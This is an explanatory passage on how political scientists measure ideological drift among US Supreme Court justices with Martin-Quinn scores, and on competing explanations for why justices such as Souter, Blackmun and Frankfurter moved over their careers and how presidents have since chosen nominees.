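Here *θ* is the justice's ideal point that term, *c* is the case's cut point, and *b* measures how sharply the case divides the justices along the line. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (the area under the bell curve), which turns the number in the brackets into a probability. If *b* is 1, a justice one unit to the right of the cut point has about an 84 percent chance of voting conservatively.

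Nobody can observe any of these numbers directly, so a computer works them out by going back and forth:

1. It starts with provisional cut points and uses them to estimate the ideal points. A justice who votes conservatively in a case with a cut point of 0.5 and liberally in a case with a cut point of 1.5 is probably somewhere between the two. Each additional vote narrows the range.
2. It then treats the ideal points as known and estimates the cut points again. If the three most liberal justices vote one way and the other six vote the other way, the cut point is probably between the third justice and the fourth.
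3. It repeats these steps many times. Each time it draws a value at random from those that fit the votes, instead of settling on a single best answer.
4. The average of a justice's draws for a term is the score, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain it is.

The draws also make it easy to compare terms. For example, the probability that Souter was more conservative in 1990 than in 1995 is the share of draws in which he is further right in 1990.

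Martin and Quinn use no information about a case's subject, so two cases with the same line-up of votes get the same cut point, even if one is about the death penalty and the other about bankruptcy. *Measuring the Justices*, from the legal data newsletter Legalytics, describes the scores as a model of voting coalitions in non-unanimous cases. The more two justices tend to vote together, the closer they are on the line.

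Martin and Quinn also assume that justices' positions change smoothly from one term to the next. This keeps one unusual term from distorting the estimates, but it may also make a sudden change look more gradual than it was.

The method can compare justices who never served together because other justices served with both. Warren retired in 1969 and Antonin Scalia arrived in 1986, but Brennan sat with each of them. The cases Warren and Brennan decided together show how far apart they were. Brennan's later cases with other colleagues show whether he moved before Scalia arrived, and his last few terms show how far he was from Scalia. The method uses all such links at once. The scores run from about −6, for Douglas, to about 4, for Clarence Thomas, with a standard deviation of about 2.

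But the method can't detect a movement by the whole Court. Suppose all nine justices vote more conservatively this year than last, and by the same amount. They may all have moved to the right, or they may have heard cases in which the conservative side was easier to support. The formula gives the same probabilities either way, because it depends only on the distance between a justice's ideal point, *θ*, and a case's cut point, *c*. Martin and Quinn have to choose between these explanations, and they always assume that the cases changed.

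This can produce strange results over long periods. A writer in The American Prospect pointed out that the scores put the Court's conservative peak in the early 1970s, when the justices established a right to abortion and struck down the death penalty. He added that Quinn, writing with Daniel Ho, had raised concerns about using the scores to compare preferences over time.

### How many justices moved

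In their 2007 article, Epstein and colleagues applied the method to the 26 justices who served ten or more terms between 1937 and 2005 and found significant drift in all but four.

| Movement | Number | Justices |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 12 | Blackmun, Brennan, Clark, Ginsburg, Kennedy, Marshall, O'Connor, Powell, Rehnquist, Souter, Stevens, Warren |
| Right | 7 | Black, Burton, Frankfurter, Jackson, Reed, Scalia, White |
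| Both ways | 3 | Burger, Douglas, Harlan |
| Stable | 4 | Breyer, Murphy, Stewart, Thomas |

The result also holds among justices who had finished their service. In *Assessing preference change on the US Supreme Court*, Martin and Quinn (2007) found significant change in 14 of 16 such justices.

Of the 19 justices who moved in one direction, 15 moved away from the party of the president who appointed them. Republican presidents appointed nine of the twelve who moved left, and Democrats appointed six of the seven who moved right. These shifts didn't necessarily disappoint the presidents. Brennan was already on the left before he moved further left, and Rehnquist was still a conservative after he moved towards the centre.

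The movement to the right is easy to overlook because most of it happened long ago, and Blackmun, Souter and O'Connor, who served more recently, moved left. Of the seven justices who moved right, only Scalia and Byron White served after 1971. Roosevelt's appointees often moved right. Felix Frankfurter, for example, began slightly left of centre in 1939 and by 1962 was more conservative than every other justice except John Marshall Harlan.

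Seven of the 26 justices were still serving at the end of the 2005 term, so the table covers only part of their careers. Breyer, for example, stayed until 2022. Martin and Quinn now publish scores through the October 2024 term on their website, and Epstein, Martin and Nelson's *Provisional Data Report* on the 2025 term includes newer scores from Quinn.

### When a movement changes a decision

A justice's shift can be statistically significant and still make little difference to the law. Scalia moved right from a position that was already very conservative. Epstein and colleagues compared his ideal points with the cut points of three cases that the liberal side won. He would probably have voted the same way at any time in his career in *Lawrence v. Texas*, on sodomy laws, and *Grutter v. Bollinger*, on race in law school admissions. They would have expected a different vote only in *Shafer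 v. South Carolina*, a death penalty case, and only if it had come up in one of three particular terms.

O'Connor moved much less than Blackmun, but her movement mattered more than Scalia's because she was probably the median justice in nine of her 25 terms. In 2003 she cast the fifth vote in *Grutter* to uphold the University of Michigan law school's admissions programme. Epstein and colleagues estimate that the Court would have had only a 32 percent chance of upholding the programme in 1994, when Anthony Kennedy was probably the median justice. They think O'Connor would probably have voted against it as late as 2000.

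In *Wiggins v. Smith* (2003), Rehnquist voted for a prisoner whose lawyer had done a poor job of arguing against a death sentence. Epstein and colleagues think that before the early 1990s he would have voted for the state. But the decision was seven to two, so the prisoner would have won even without his vote.

Estimates like these combine a justice's position in one year with a case's cut point from another, so they are only as reliable as the common scale connecting the years. O'Connor served with the same eight colleagues from 1994 until 2005, so comparing her positions in 1994 and 2003 seems reasonable. Epstein and colleagues also suggest that Frank Murphy, who died in 1949, would have fallen between Souter and Breyer on the Court of 2005. That comparison spans more than 50 years, during which the whole Court could have moved without the method detecting it.

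### Farnsworth's reply

Ward Farnsworth's *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices* (2007) replies to the drift article in the same law review. Farnsworth, then a law professor at Boston University, questioned how well the scores measure drift in particular. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic Round-Up*, he explained how the scores work and identified several important limitations. The blog's writer thought it obvious that justices drift and did not dispute that the scores are useful, but he also doubted how Epstein and colleagues had used them to measure drift.

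The method cannot detect movement by the whole Court. This is one reason to doubt its results, but it cannot explain all of them. In the 1990s, Souter's scores moved left while Scalia's moved right. If the whole Court was moving left undetected, Scalia may have stayed where he was, but Souter moved even further left than his scores suggest. An undetected move to the right would have the opposite effect, so at least one of the two must have changed.

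A change in the cases' subject matter is harder to rule out. The cut points allow for cases that become easier or harder for all the justices, but not for cases that appeal to one justice more than to his usual allies. Some scholars make this argument about White, whom John F. Kennedy appointed in 1962 and who, they say, supported individual rights in many areas but voted conservatively on law enforcement. If the Court took more criminal cases, White would side with the conservatives more often, and his score would rise even if his views hadn't changed. Epstein and colleagues still read his scores as evidence that he moved right in stages.

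Kennedy's scores are similarly puzzling. They show him moving to the right between 2008 and 2010, but the article in *The American Prospect* noted that the Court was not reaching conservative results more often. One of the best-known conservative decisions of those years, *Citizens United v. FEC*, allowed corporations to spend money on elections, but Kennedy's position in it was consistent with his earlier ones.

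The scores are therefore better evidence that two justices moved apart than that either changed his beliefs. Pairs of similar cases can show a change of belief, as Blackmun's death penalty cases do, but few justices have left such clear examples.

### What a first term reveals

Commentators often predict a new justice's career from the first year. In 1991 the chair of the Democratic National Committee said that Souter was "slowly demonstrating his loyalty to Republican extremism". Brennan thought a new justice couldn't predict even his own votes. In 1986 he said of the job, "You simply cannot study it from afar and expect to know it."

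Political scientists have disagreed about whether first terms are unusual. Timothy Hagle found in 1993 that most justices' voting was less stable in their first year than in the rest of their careers. Sandra Wood and her colleagues studied justices who served between 1888 and 1940 and found that about half went through a period of adjustment. In 2000 Charles Shipan concluded that the instability was not widespread enough to count as a general phenomenon.

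Epstein, Quinn and colleagues (2008), in *On the perils of drawing inferences about Supreme Court justices*, traced part of the problem to how these researchers compared terms, often setting a justice's first term against the average of all later ones. They imagined a justice who votes for criminal defendants 10 percent of the time in his first term and averages 20 percent in later terms. The difference is too small to be significant, so he looks stable. But the average could hide a steady climb that made him a very different justice within ten years.

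For 22 of the 26 justices studied, voting in the first term differed significantly from voting in more than half of the later terms, each compared separately. In those later terms, eleven justices were further left than in their first, nine were further right, and Douglas and Rehnquist were at first further right and then further left. The exceptions were Stewart, Burger, Kennedy and Murphy, and only Murphy never differed significantly from his first term.

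The 2007 article also found 22 justices who changed and four who did not, but its four included Breyer and Thomas instead of Burger and Kennedy. The two studies tested for different kinds of change. A justice can drift back and forth while usually staying near where he began, as Burger did, or he can vote consistently after an unusual first year.

A justice's early ideological movement can affect the law if an important case arrives at the right time. Epstein and colleagues estimate that Souter would probably have voted to allow prayers at school graduations if *Lee v. Weisman* had reached the Court in his first term instead of his second. But they place him only slightly to the left of the dividing line between the two sides of the case in 1991, so his vote would have been close in either term.

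First terms are also limited evidence because they contain only one year's cases and there is no earlier term on the Court to compare them with. Linda Greenhouse, reviewing Souter's first term for the New York Times, noted that it had included an unusually high number of criminal cases, the area where he agreed most consistently with Rehnquist. The scores would not fully correct for this distortion, for the same reason that they may exaggerate White's movement to the right.

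### Forecasts from newspaper editorials

Newspaper editorials written before a justice has cast any votes are a good guide to how the justice will vote. Segal and Cover introduced scores based on these editorials in 1989 and reported a correlation of 0.80 between the scores and justices' votes in civil liberties cases. Epstein and colleagues found almost the same correlation, 0.797, for votes on all subjects between 1953 and 2005. A correlation of that size means the scores account for about 64% of the variation among justices.

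This correlation is for votes over a whole career, and a career average can hide a lot of change. A justice who is conservative for twelve years and liberal for the next twelve will look like a moderate. To see how well the forecasts hold up over time, Epstein and colleagues used the editorial scores to predict each justice's ideal point in the first and tenth terms.

Their equations must use a different version of the editorial score from the usual one, because a higher score predicts a more conservative justice. The numbers fit a scale from −1 (very liberal) to 1 (very conservative), with 0 for a moderate. A score of 0.8 on that scale means that editors consider the nominee very conservative. It is equivalent to 0.1 on the usual scale, close to Burger's 0.115.

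The residual error in the table is roughly how far the equations' predictions typically miss. The last three rows show what the equations imply for the nominee with a score of 0.8.

| | First term | Tenth term |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast ideal point | 0.386 + 1.602 × score | 0.367 + 1.464 × score |
| Residual error | 1.021 | 1.402 |
| Forecast for a score of 0.8 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| Chance of an ideal point below 0 | about 5% | about 14% |
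| Chance of an ideal point below 0.5 | about 13% | about 23% |

The 5 percent comes from dividing the forecast of 1.67 by the typical miss of 1.021, which puts zero about 1.63 typical misses below the forecast. In a normal distribution, about 5 percent of cases fall at least that far below the average. In the tenth term, zero is only about 1.10 typical misses below the forecast, and about 14 percent of cases fall below it.

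The forecast hardly changes between the first term and the tenth, but the uncertainty around it grows by 37 percent. In the first term, 95 percent of nominees like this one should have ideal points between about −0.3 and 3.7. By the tenth term, the range widens to about −1.2 to 4.3. A justice at the low end of that range would be nearly as liberal as Murphy, who scored −1.64 in 1947, and one at the high end would be as conservative as Rehnquist was in the mid-1970s.

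These percentages assume that the misses are normally distributed and equally large for every kind of nominee, and that the numbers in the equations are exact. Epstein and colleagues estimated those numbers from only 28 justices for the first term and 26 for the tenth. Allowing for this uncertainty would raise the 5 percent to about 6 percent, judging by the interval they give for Blackmun. Zero is also an arbitrary point on the scale, not the boundary between liberal and conservative justices. If the line is at 0.5 instead, the chances of crossing it are much higher, as the last row shows.

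Epstein and colleagues warn that some of the scatter comes from the scales. Editorial scores have a fixed range, and many nominees are at one end or the other, but ideal points have no limit. So a justice can be far more conservative than any editorial score could predict.

Blackmun was almost exactly like the nominee in the example. His first-term votes closely matched his forecast, and his average over the rest of his career was −0.19.

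Only part of the error in the tenth term comes from justices changing, because the squared error is already about half as large in the first term. Some of that early error is noise in the scores, but some must come from newspapers misjudging nominees, or from nominees whose views nobody could have known.

Epstein and colleagues conclude that presidents should care less about ideology and more about a nominee's qualifications and value in elections. This seems to go too far, because the editorials still predict ideal points in the tenth term fairly well, with a slope more than three times its standard error. Ideology is an imperfect guide, but still a useful one for presidents.

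They also suggest that a president could allow for drift to the left by choosing nominees more conservative than himself, though that would not help much in the example. Raising the nominee's score from 0.8 to 1, the highest possible, lowers the chance that the justice's ideal point is below zero in the tenth term from about 14 percent to about 10 percent.

### The president's own views

Newspaper editors and presidents may expect different things from the same nominee. In *Buyer Beware?* (2000), Segal, Timpone and Howard compared justices' votes with the views of the presidents who appointed them. They asked 100 political scientists who study the presidency to rate how liberal each president since Franklin Roosevelt was, from 0 to 100, separately on economic and social policy. The 61 who replied rated Lyndon Johnson the most liberal on social policy and Ronald Reagan by far the most conservative.

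The ratings predicted votes reasonably well. For every ten points further left the scholars rated a president, his justices' share of liberal votes rose by about 4.2 percentage points in civil liberties cases and 3.4 in economic cases. So if two presidents were 50 points apart, their appointees would differ by about 21 percentage points on civil liberties and 17 on economics.

The connection between presidents' views and their appointees' votes weakened the longer justices served. Segal and colleagues could no longer distinguish it from zero after ten terms in economic cases and after only four in civil liberties cases.

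This does not prove that the connection disappeared. Fewer justices serve for long periods, so a weak relationship is harder to detect in later terms. The scholars also rated the presidents in 1995, decades after many of the appointments, and may have been influenced by what the justices went on to do. The study uses percentages of liberal votes, so it can't fully separate a change in the justices from a change in the cases. A president's general views can also differ from what he wants from a particular nominee. Eisenhower's views would do little to predict Brennan's votes if he chose Brennan mainly to please Catholic voters.

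Still, four or even ten terms is a short time on the Court. Only seven of the 32 justices appointed between 1937 and 2004 served fewer than ten terms. The 26 justices in the drift study had already served an average of 21.4 years, and some stayed for many more.

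## Which nominees change, and why

Most justices' voting shifts over a long career, so a president who wants lasting influence would like to know which nominees are least likely to change. Some scholars look for warning signs in a nominee's past, such as a short public record or no government experience in Washington. Others think justices change because of what happens to them once they are on the Court. The evidence for all these explanations comes from the same few dozen justices.

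### Experience in public life

Szmer and Songer (2005), in *The Effects of Information on the Accuracy of Presidential Assessments*, argue that presidents misjudge nominees more when they have less information about them. They used a nominee's earlier experience in legislatures, the executive branch, the courts and universities to measure how much a president could find out, because each kind of work leaves a record for White House lawyers to read.

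They then asked whether experienced nominees voted more in line with the president's own views. A standard model of votes, called a probit, assumes that a president's views are an equally good guide to all his appointees. Szmer and Songer used a version (a heteroskedastic probit) that lets some appointees be harder to predict than others. In simplified form, the chance that a justice votes the president's way is

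Φ(*v*/*s*)

Here *v* is how strongly the president's views point in one direction, *s* is the uncertainty about the nominee, and Φ is the bell-curve function used in the Martin-Quinn method. If *v* and *s* are both 1, the chance is about 84 percent. Raising *s* to 2 lowers it to about 69 percent.

Szmer and Songer found that more experience was associated with more accurate forecasts, even after controlling for how much the president cared about the issues and where he stood relative to the Senate and the sitting justices at the time of the nomination.

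This supports the idea that thin records cause surprises, but that idea doesn't explain the famous cases very well. Warren, Blackmun and Souter had long records in public life that included little about the constitutional questions they would face. Brennan's record was more revealing, but Eisenhower's advisers made little use of it.

Forecasts may also be more accurate for experienced nominees because presidents who care a great deal about ideology tend to pick people with long records and read those records carefully. A president who mainly wanted to please Catholic voters would forecast less accurately.

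### Service in the executive branch

Michael Dorf, a law professor who once clerked for Anthony Kennedy, proposed a much simpler test. *Does Federal Executive Branch Experience Explain Why Some Republican Supreme Court Justices...* (2006) covers the twelve justices whom Republican presidents had appointed since Nixon took office. Burger, Rehnquist, Scalia, Thomas, John Roberts and Samuel Alito had held important jobs in the federal executive branch, while Blackmun, Powell, Stevens, O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter had not. Every justice with that experience cast a smaller share of liberal votes than every justice without it.

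Dorf thinks committed conservatives sought the top legal jobs in Republican administrations and were more likely to get them. They often gave up better-paid work for these jobs, he told the ABA Journal, and a later president could ask their former colleagues what they were like. Dorf doesn't think working for a president stops people from changing their minds. Presidents chose outsiders when something else mattered more than ideology, as when Bush wanted to avoid a confirmation fight. If Dorf is right, many of the six outsiders were less conservative from the start, which would explain why they surprised people but not why their views changed.

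Dorf also wrote that justices without executive experience "evolve" and those with it do not. *Executive Branch Socialization and Deference on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Robinson 2012) lists the federal executive posts that justices held before joining the Court. Combining this list with the shifts that Epstein and colleagues found among 26 long-serving justices gives a rough check on Dorf's claim for both parties' nominees.

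| | Moved left | Moved right | Both ways | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive experience (14) | Clark, Marshall, Rehnquist | Frankfurter, Jackson, Reed, Scalia, White | Burger, Douglas, Harlan | Breyer, Murphy, Thomas |
| None (12) | Blackmun, Brennan, Ginsburg, Kennedy, O'Connor, Powell, Souter, Stevens, Warren | Black, Burton | | Stewart |

Executive branch experience did little to keep justices from moving ideologically. Eleven of the fourteen justices with it moved significantly, as did eleven of the twelve without it. The groups differed much more in direction, with nine of the twelve without experience moving left, compared with three of the fourteen with it. Party accounts for some of this gap, since Democratic presidents appointed four of the five experienced justices who moved right.

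Among the Republican appointees Dorf studied, all six without executive experience moved left. Of the four experienced ones who had served long enough to measure, Rehnquist moved left, Scalia moved right, Burger went back and forth and Thomas did not move. Dorf's rule that executive experience predicts which Republican appointees "evolve" therefore works if the word means moving a long way to the left. Robinson found no relationship between executive experience and ideology among Democratic appointees between 1937 and 2007.

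Dorf soon conceded, in *Why Do Some Republican Supreme Court Justices "Evolve" While Others Don't?* on Dorf on Law, that Burger might not have been more conservative than Kennedy. In 1971 Burger had written that school authorities could choose to give each school a set ratio of Black to white students. In 2007 Kennedy joined part of an opinion striking down plans of that kind in Seattle and Louisville. Dorf said he had found only a strong correlation in "an admittedly small data set". He still thought Burger should count as a conservative, because ideology has to be measured relative to a justice's colleagues, and Burger's included Douglas, Brennan and Marshall. That measure fairly describes Burger's place on his own Court, but it makes it harder to tell whether his views, or any other justice's, changed over time.

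Robinson disagreed with Dorf about the cause. He suspected that people who work for a president learn to see things from the president's side, and he tested this on 916 votes in 107 cases about presidential power from 1942 to 2007, including disputes over war powers and executive privilege. After he controlled for ideology, the president's popularity and several other influences, justices with executive experience were about nine percentage points more likely to side with the president. Each extra year of that experience added about one point.

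The effect of extra years in the executive branch is what Robinson would expect if the job had shaped the justices. But he acknowledges that people who already favoured a strong presidency might have stayed there longer. He expected the effect to fade as justices spent more time on the Court, but found no sign that it did. Ideology mattered far more than experience. The most liberal justices were about 34 points less likely to support the president than the most conservative ones.

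The 916 votes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because only 20 of the justices who cast them had executive experience, and each voted many times. Robinson's study makes it more believable that an earlier job has a lasting influence, but only on a narrow set of cases. It doesn't show that executive service stops justices from drifting on abortion or the death penalty.

### Consistency in earlier writing

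How a nominee reasons might predict later change better than the nominee's past jobs do. Owens and Wedeking (2012), in *Predicting drift on politically insulated institutions*, used software designed by psychologists to analyze more than 1,000 speeches, articles and separate opinions that justices had written before their nominations.

The software counts certain kinds of words, such as those that express causes, doubt or certainty. Researchers combine the counts into a score for each text's cognitive complexity, which is roughly how far the writer weighs several possibilities instead of treating the question as simple. A writer is consistent if the score varies little from one text to the next. Suppose one nominee's texts score 4, 5 and 6 and another's score 1, 5 and 9. Both average 5, but the second nominee is much less consistent. Owens and Wedeking found that inconsistent writers drifted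 more once they were on the Court.

One explanation is that people with a settled way of looking at the world find it harder to revise their views. But a nominee's writing can also vary because the tasks vary. A speech to a bar association and a dissent in a tax case call for different kinds of reasoning, and someone else may have drafted either one. The measure gives no obvious indication of which way a justice will move. And Owens and Wedeking were explaining drift that people could already see, which is easier than predicting it.

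Dahl tried the method on possible nominees. When Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, 26 sitting judges on President Trump's list had written enough to analyse. Dahl collected their 1,723 concurring and dissenting opinions, more than three million words, for The Conversation and compared their consistency with that of Thomas and Souter before they joined the Court. All 26 fell between the two. Barbara Lagoa seemed the least likely to drift and William Pryor the most likely, but Dahl concluded that all of them would be reliably conservative.

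The conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. Souter moved so far that a justice could drift much less than he did and still disappoint a president. Dahl's other calculation was more useful. It estimated the furthest each judge might move in ten years if he or she drifted only to the left. Even then, all but one would still be more conservative than Chief Justice Roberts. But Dahl had to infer each judge's starting position from the politics of his or her appointment to a lower court.

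Trump chose Amy Coney Barrett. As conservatives had hoped, she voted to overturn *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 and to end race-conscious university admissions in 2023. But in March 2025 she and Roberts joined the three liberals in refusing to block a judge's order that the Trump administration pay about $2 billion for foreign aid work already done. Some of Trump's advisers had doubted that she was conservative enough, according to a 2025 New York Times article quoted by Outside the Beltway. The article also says that Roberts assigned her the majority opinion in a pipeline case early on, but she changed her mind. She wrote the dissent, which Thomas, Neil Gorsuch and the liberal Elena Kagan joined.

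Conservative writers place all three of Trump's first-term appointees about where Dahl's scores would put them. Blackman (2025), in *Reviewing the Three Trump Appointees*, says progressives would have fared far worse if the three had been like Scalia, Thomas and Alito. The American Spectator's *Does the Right Still Believe in 'No More Souters'?* finds no "Souter-like betrayal" among them but no stalwarts either. So Dahl's forecast has held up, but nearly every justice a Republican has appointed since Nixon would fit between Thomas and Souter, and Barrett won't complete her first ten years on the Court until 2030.

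### Whose approval judges want

The political scientist Lawrence Baum argues that judges want the approval of particular audiences, such as law professors, other judges and political allies, and that this affects their decisions. He found that Republican appointees who were new to Washington were more likely to move left on civil rights and liberties than those who had worked there before, even after adjusting for changes in the issues from term to term. According to Robinson, Baum tentatively suggested that newcomers were more influenced by a liberal social world.

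Linda Greenhouse, the reporter who studied Blackmun's papers, has a similar theory. According to The Wilson Quarterly, she thinks moving to Washington in middle age for such a prominent job profoundly disrupts people's lives and makes them more open to new ideas.

Conservatives tell a less flattering version, which they named after Greenhouse. Newsweek's *O’Connor’s Rightful Heir?* reports that conservative lawyers in Washington use "Greenhouse effect" for the subtle pressure that moves justices to the left unless they arrive with very firm views. The columnist Thomas Sowell, who took credit for the name in the Picayune Item's *High court and low politics*, thought journalists portrayed judges who drifted left as compassionate and brilliant, and those who resisted as narrow. He cited Laurence Silberman, one of the judges Bush considered in 1990, who said that from what he had seen, such treatment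 did matter to judges. After a 2007 talk in which Greenhouse said people should expect judges to change their opinions, someone asked her about the effect and she smiled, according to Olson (2007).

Robert Bork blamed "elite opinion" more generally, meaning the views of universities, the media and foundations. In an article on Harvard Law School's website, the law professor Jon Hanson asks why judges who began on the right would give up the friends and mentors who helped them reach the Court in favour of people who disagreed with them.

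Souter is hard to explain with any of these theories. He avoided publicity and went home to New Hampshire every summer, yet he kept moving left. Ginsburg also moved left, although she had been a judge in Washington for thirteen years before joining the Court. Blackmun fits much better, since the public reaction to *Roe* seems to have affected him.

Baum's finding is also hard to separate from Dorf's, because most of the Republican appointees who were new to Washington had no executive experience either. Alito is a partial test because he had worked in Reagan's Justice Department but was living in New Jersey when George W. Bush chose him. In 2007 Lee Epstein told the ABA Journal that "maybe coming from outside D.C. means he'll change, too." He has remained one of the most conservative justices, as Dorf expected.

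Baum and Neal Devins have since argued that elites have divided along party lines. A review of their book in Chronicles, a conservative magazine, cites the Federalist Society, which has 70,000 members and gives conservative justices an admiring audience. If the theory is right, seeking approval would now keep Republican appointees on the right. But by then presidents were also choosing nominees more carefully, so either change could explain the steadier votes.

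### Colleagues old and new

Justices spend years working with the same few people, and their views may move towards or away from those of their colleagues. The ABA Journal reports that some people trace O'Connor's movement towards the centre to the way Scalia disparaged her opinions. Blackmun's quarrel with Burger may be another example.

Smirnov and Smith (2011), in *Drift, Draft, or Drag*, used Martin-Quinn scores to study 203 reactions by sitting justices to 26 changes in the Court's membership between 1937 and 2004. The justices most often moved in the opposite direction from the change, rather than moving with it or ignoring it, and those whose position suffered most from the change responded most strongly. Sitting justices moved right between 1938 and 1948, when Roosevelt's appointees took the Court to the left, and moved left between 1975 and 1995, when new appointees were more conservative.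 Smirnov and Smith think the justices were protecting the Court's credibility by preventing sudden changes in the law.

Blackmun said something similar when he described his job as keeping the Court in balance. But part of the pattern may come from how the scores are calculated. A new justice has no earlier votes, so the method has to estimate the positions of the newcomer and the other eight at the same time. If it places a very conservative newcomer a little too close to the centre, it will tend to place the others a little too far left to keep the distances right, and they would appear to have moved away from the newcomer when they had not. Newcomers also can't explain why O'Connor and Souter moved between 1994 and 2005, when no new justices joined the Court.

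### Years of hearing cases

Dorf (2010), in *Becoming Justice Stevens*, considers how the work itself might change a justice's views. John Paul Stevens, whom Gerald Ford appointed in 1975, voted in 1976 to uphold new death penalty laws. In 2008 he said that three decades of trying to apply that decision had convinced him that executions were unconstitutional. Blackmun reached the same conclusion in 1994, and Lewis Powell told his biographer after retiring that he had come to favour abolition. All three had watched the system fail repeatedly. But as Dorf points out, experience could just as easily turn a justice against a liberal policy, so it doesn't explain why so many moved left.

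Justices may also change along with public attitudes. In 1986 O'Connor voted to uphold a law against sodomy, and in 2003 she voted to strike one down. She offered a legal distinction between the two cases, but Dorf thinks her views of homosexuality had changed along with the public's. He doubts that this explains much in general. Societies often change because older people die and younger ones with different attitudes replace them, so justices who serve into their seventies and eighties ought to lag behind.

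Dorf suggests that American constitutional law has a "liberal bias". The Constitution states broad principles such as equal protection, and Benjamin Cardozo, writing before he joined the Supreme Court, observed that a legal principle tends "to expand itself to the limit of its logic". On this view, a justice who applies such principles evenly will keep extending rights to more people. Dorf calls this hypothesis unproved. It also does not easily explain the seven justices who moved right, because they were applying the same Constitution.

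### Felix Frankfurter and the changing docket

Roosevelt appointed Felix Frankfurter, one of those seven, in 1939. Frankfurter was a Harvard law professor and had been in the "Brains Trust", Roosevelt's circle of New Deal advisers, according to the History News Network's *How the Republican Party Took Over the Supreme Court*. The Court had struck down several New Deal laws in 1935 and 1936, and Roosevelt wanted justices who would let the government regulate the economy. Frankfurter had argued for years that unelected judges should not replace the legislature's views with their own, and on economic questions he voted as Roosevelt had hoped.

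The argument over economic regulation was nearly finished by then, and the Court began to hear more cases about civil liberties. Frankfurter applied much the same principle to them. In 1940 he wrote the opinion that let a Pennsylvania school district expel two Jehovah's Witness children for refusing to salute the flag. When the Court reversed itself in 1943, he dissented, writing that, as a Jew, he was hardly indifferent to religious freedom, but that his personal opinions were irrelevant. In 1951 he voted to uphold the convictions of Communist Party leaders. In one of his last opinions, in 1962, he dissented from Brennan's ruling that federal courts could hear complaints about unequal legislative districts.

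Frankfurter could move from just left of centre to the Court's right edge while his idea of a judge's job hardly changed. He believed in deferring to legislatures, which counted as liberal when they set minimum wages and as conservative when they punished children who refused to salute the flag. David Strauss makes the same point about New Deal liberals, many of whom could look conservative on race or civil liberties.

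The changed docket only partly explains Frankfurter. Black, Douglas and Murphy, whom Roosevelt had also appointed, sided with the school district alongside him in 1940 but with the Jehovah's Witnesses in 1943. They heard the same cases as Frankfurter, so the new cases brought out a disagreement that economic cases had hidden. Nobody choosing a justice in the 1930s had much reason to look for it, and Frankfurter's past would have been misleading anyway. He had helped found the American Civil Liberties Union and had campaigned for a new trial for Sacco and Vanzetti, two Italian anarchists who were facing execution. Supporting these causes as a citizen didn't show what he thought judges had the power to impose.

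Frankfurter also doesn't fit the social explanations well. He came from Harvard and had many friends among professors and journalists, but he moved to the right. Even then, he didn't seem conservative at all on some issues, favoring strict limits on police searches and a strict separation of church and state.

It is very hard to test whether a justice would have voted differently if a case had come up earlier, because many of the issues would have been different. Kellermann (2007), in *Judicial Drift?*, raises this objection to estimates of how O'Connor would have voted in earlier years on the University of Michigan law school's admissions policy, the issue in *Grutter v. Bollinger*. If the case had arrived in 1985, he writes, "it would not have been Grutter." The university had different admissions policies then (Kellermann was admitted as an undergraduate under one it later dropped), and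 the Court had not yet decided several of the cases that shaped the argument.

### Thirty justices and many possible causes

All these explanations have some evidence behind them, partly because it is easy to find patterns among so few people. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher studying 26 justices has a 5 percent chance of finding a link between drift and an unrelated trait. If the researcher tests 20 such traits separately, the chance of at least one false finding is about 64 percent. Besides the causes already discussed, researchers could test a justice's age, religion, home region, law school or family background, and could define drift or executive experience in several ways.

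With 26 justices, a correlation has to be about 0.39 to be statistically significant. If a trait's true correlation with drift is a modest 0.3, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. When it did, it would overestimate the correlation, because estimates below 0.39 would not be significant. Studies like these can therefore miss real causes as well as report false ones.

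Dorf's pattern is less likely to be luck. If six of twelve justices share a trait unrelated to ideology, the chance that all six are more conservative than the other six, or all more liberal, is one in 462. Even if he had tried 50 such traits, he would have had only about a 10 percent chance of finding a split this clean. But Dorf had little evidence about Roberts and Alito when he wrote, was unsure about Burger, and looked only at Republican appointees since 1969. Adding Eisenhower's five appointees wouldn't weaken his case, because Harlan, the only one with federal executive experience, became one of the Court's leading conservatives, but adding the Democratic appointees would.

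Researchers could get a larger sample by studying lower courts, which have hundreds of judges. The SCOTUSblog writer who summarised Dorf's essay suspected that Dorf's rule would not work there. Even a clear result would be hard to apply to the Supreme Court, since lower-court judges have less freedom to act on a change in their views. The alternative is to wait for new justices. Presidents appointed 33 between 1937 and 2004, and at that rate the sample would not double until about 2071.

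## How nominees have been selected since Souter

Republicans who felt betrayed by Souter adopted the slogan "No more Souters." They wanted presidents to choose nominees whose views anyone could check, instead of relying on the word of a nominee's friends. George W. Bush was the first Republican president to fill a seat after Souter had plainly moved left. One of his nominees, Harriet Miers, withdrew in 2005, largely because conservatives would not accept Bush's assurances about her.

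### Harriet Miers

On October 3, 2005, Bush nominated Harriet Miers to replace Sandra Day O'Connor. Miers was his White House counsel, had been his personal lawyer in Texas, and had run the search for a nominee. She had never been a judge and had written almost nothing about the Constitution. Bush told reporters he knew her well enough to be sure she would have the same philosophy in twenty years.

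Sununu had given Bush's father much the same assurance about Souter, and conservatives refused to accept it again. Late in October, newspapers reported a 1993 speech in which Miers had seemed sympathetic to letting individuals decide matters such as abortion. She withdrew on October 27, officially because senators were asking for confidential White House papers.

Four days later Bush chose Samuel Alito, who had been an appeals judge for fifteen years. In 1985, applying for a promotion in Reagan's Justice Department, Alito had written that the Constitution did not protect a right to abortion. Bush may have been right about how Miers would have voted, but his supporters no longer treated a president's personal knowledge of a nominee as evidence.

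Alito, Brett Kavanaugh (twelve years) and Neil Gorsuch (more than ten) had long records as appeals judges when they were nominated. John Roberts had been an appeals judge for only two years and Amy Coney Barrett for less than three, but both had left other evidence of their views. Roberts had written memos as a young lawyer in Reagan's White House, and Barrett had written for years as a law professor, including about when judges should abandon precedent.

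Cameron and Kastellec (2025), in *The Supreme Court*, describe the typical recent nominee as a legal "Super-Tech": a federal judge, former executive branch lawyer and law professor with a degree from a top law school. These credentials have become much more common among nominees but not among the others on presidents' short lists, so presidents seem to be picking the candidates who have them.

### The Federalist Society and the published lists

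The Federalist Society, founded in 1982, became the main place where Republican lawyers could learn how a possible nominee thought. Lynch's *The Conservative Ideological Drift of Federalist Society-Associated Justices* counts seven society affiliates among the nine justices who joined the Court under Republican presidents since 1986. The exceptions are Anthony Kennedy and Souter.

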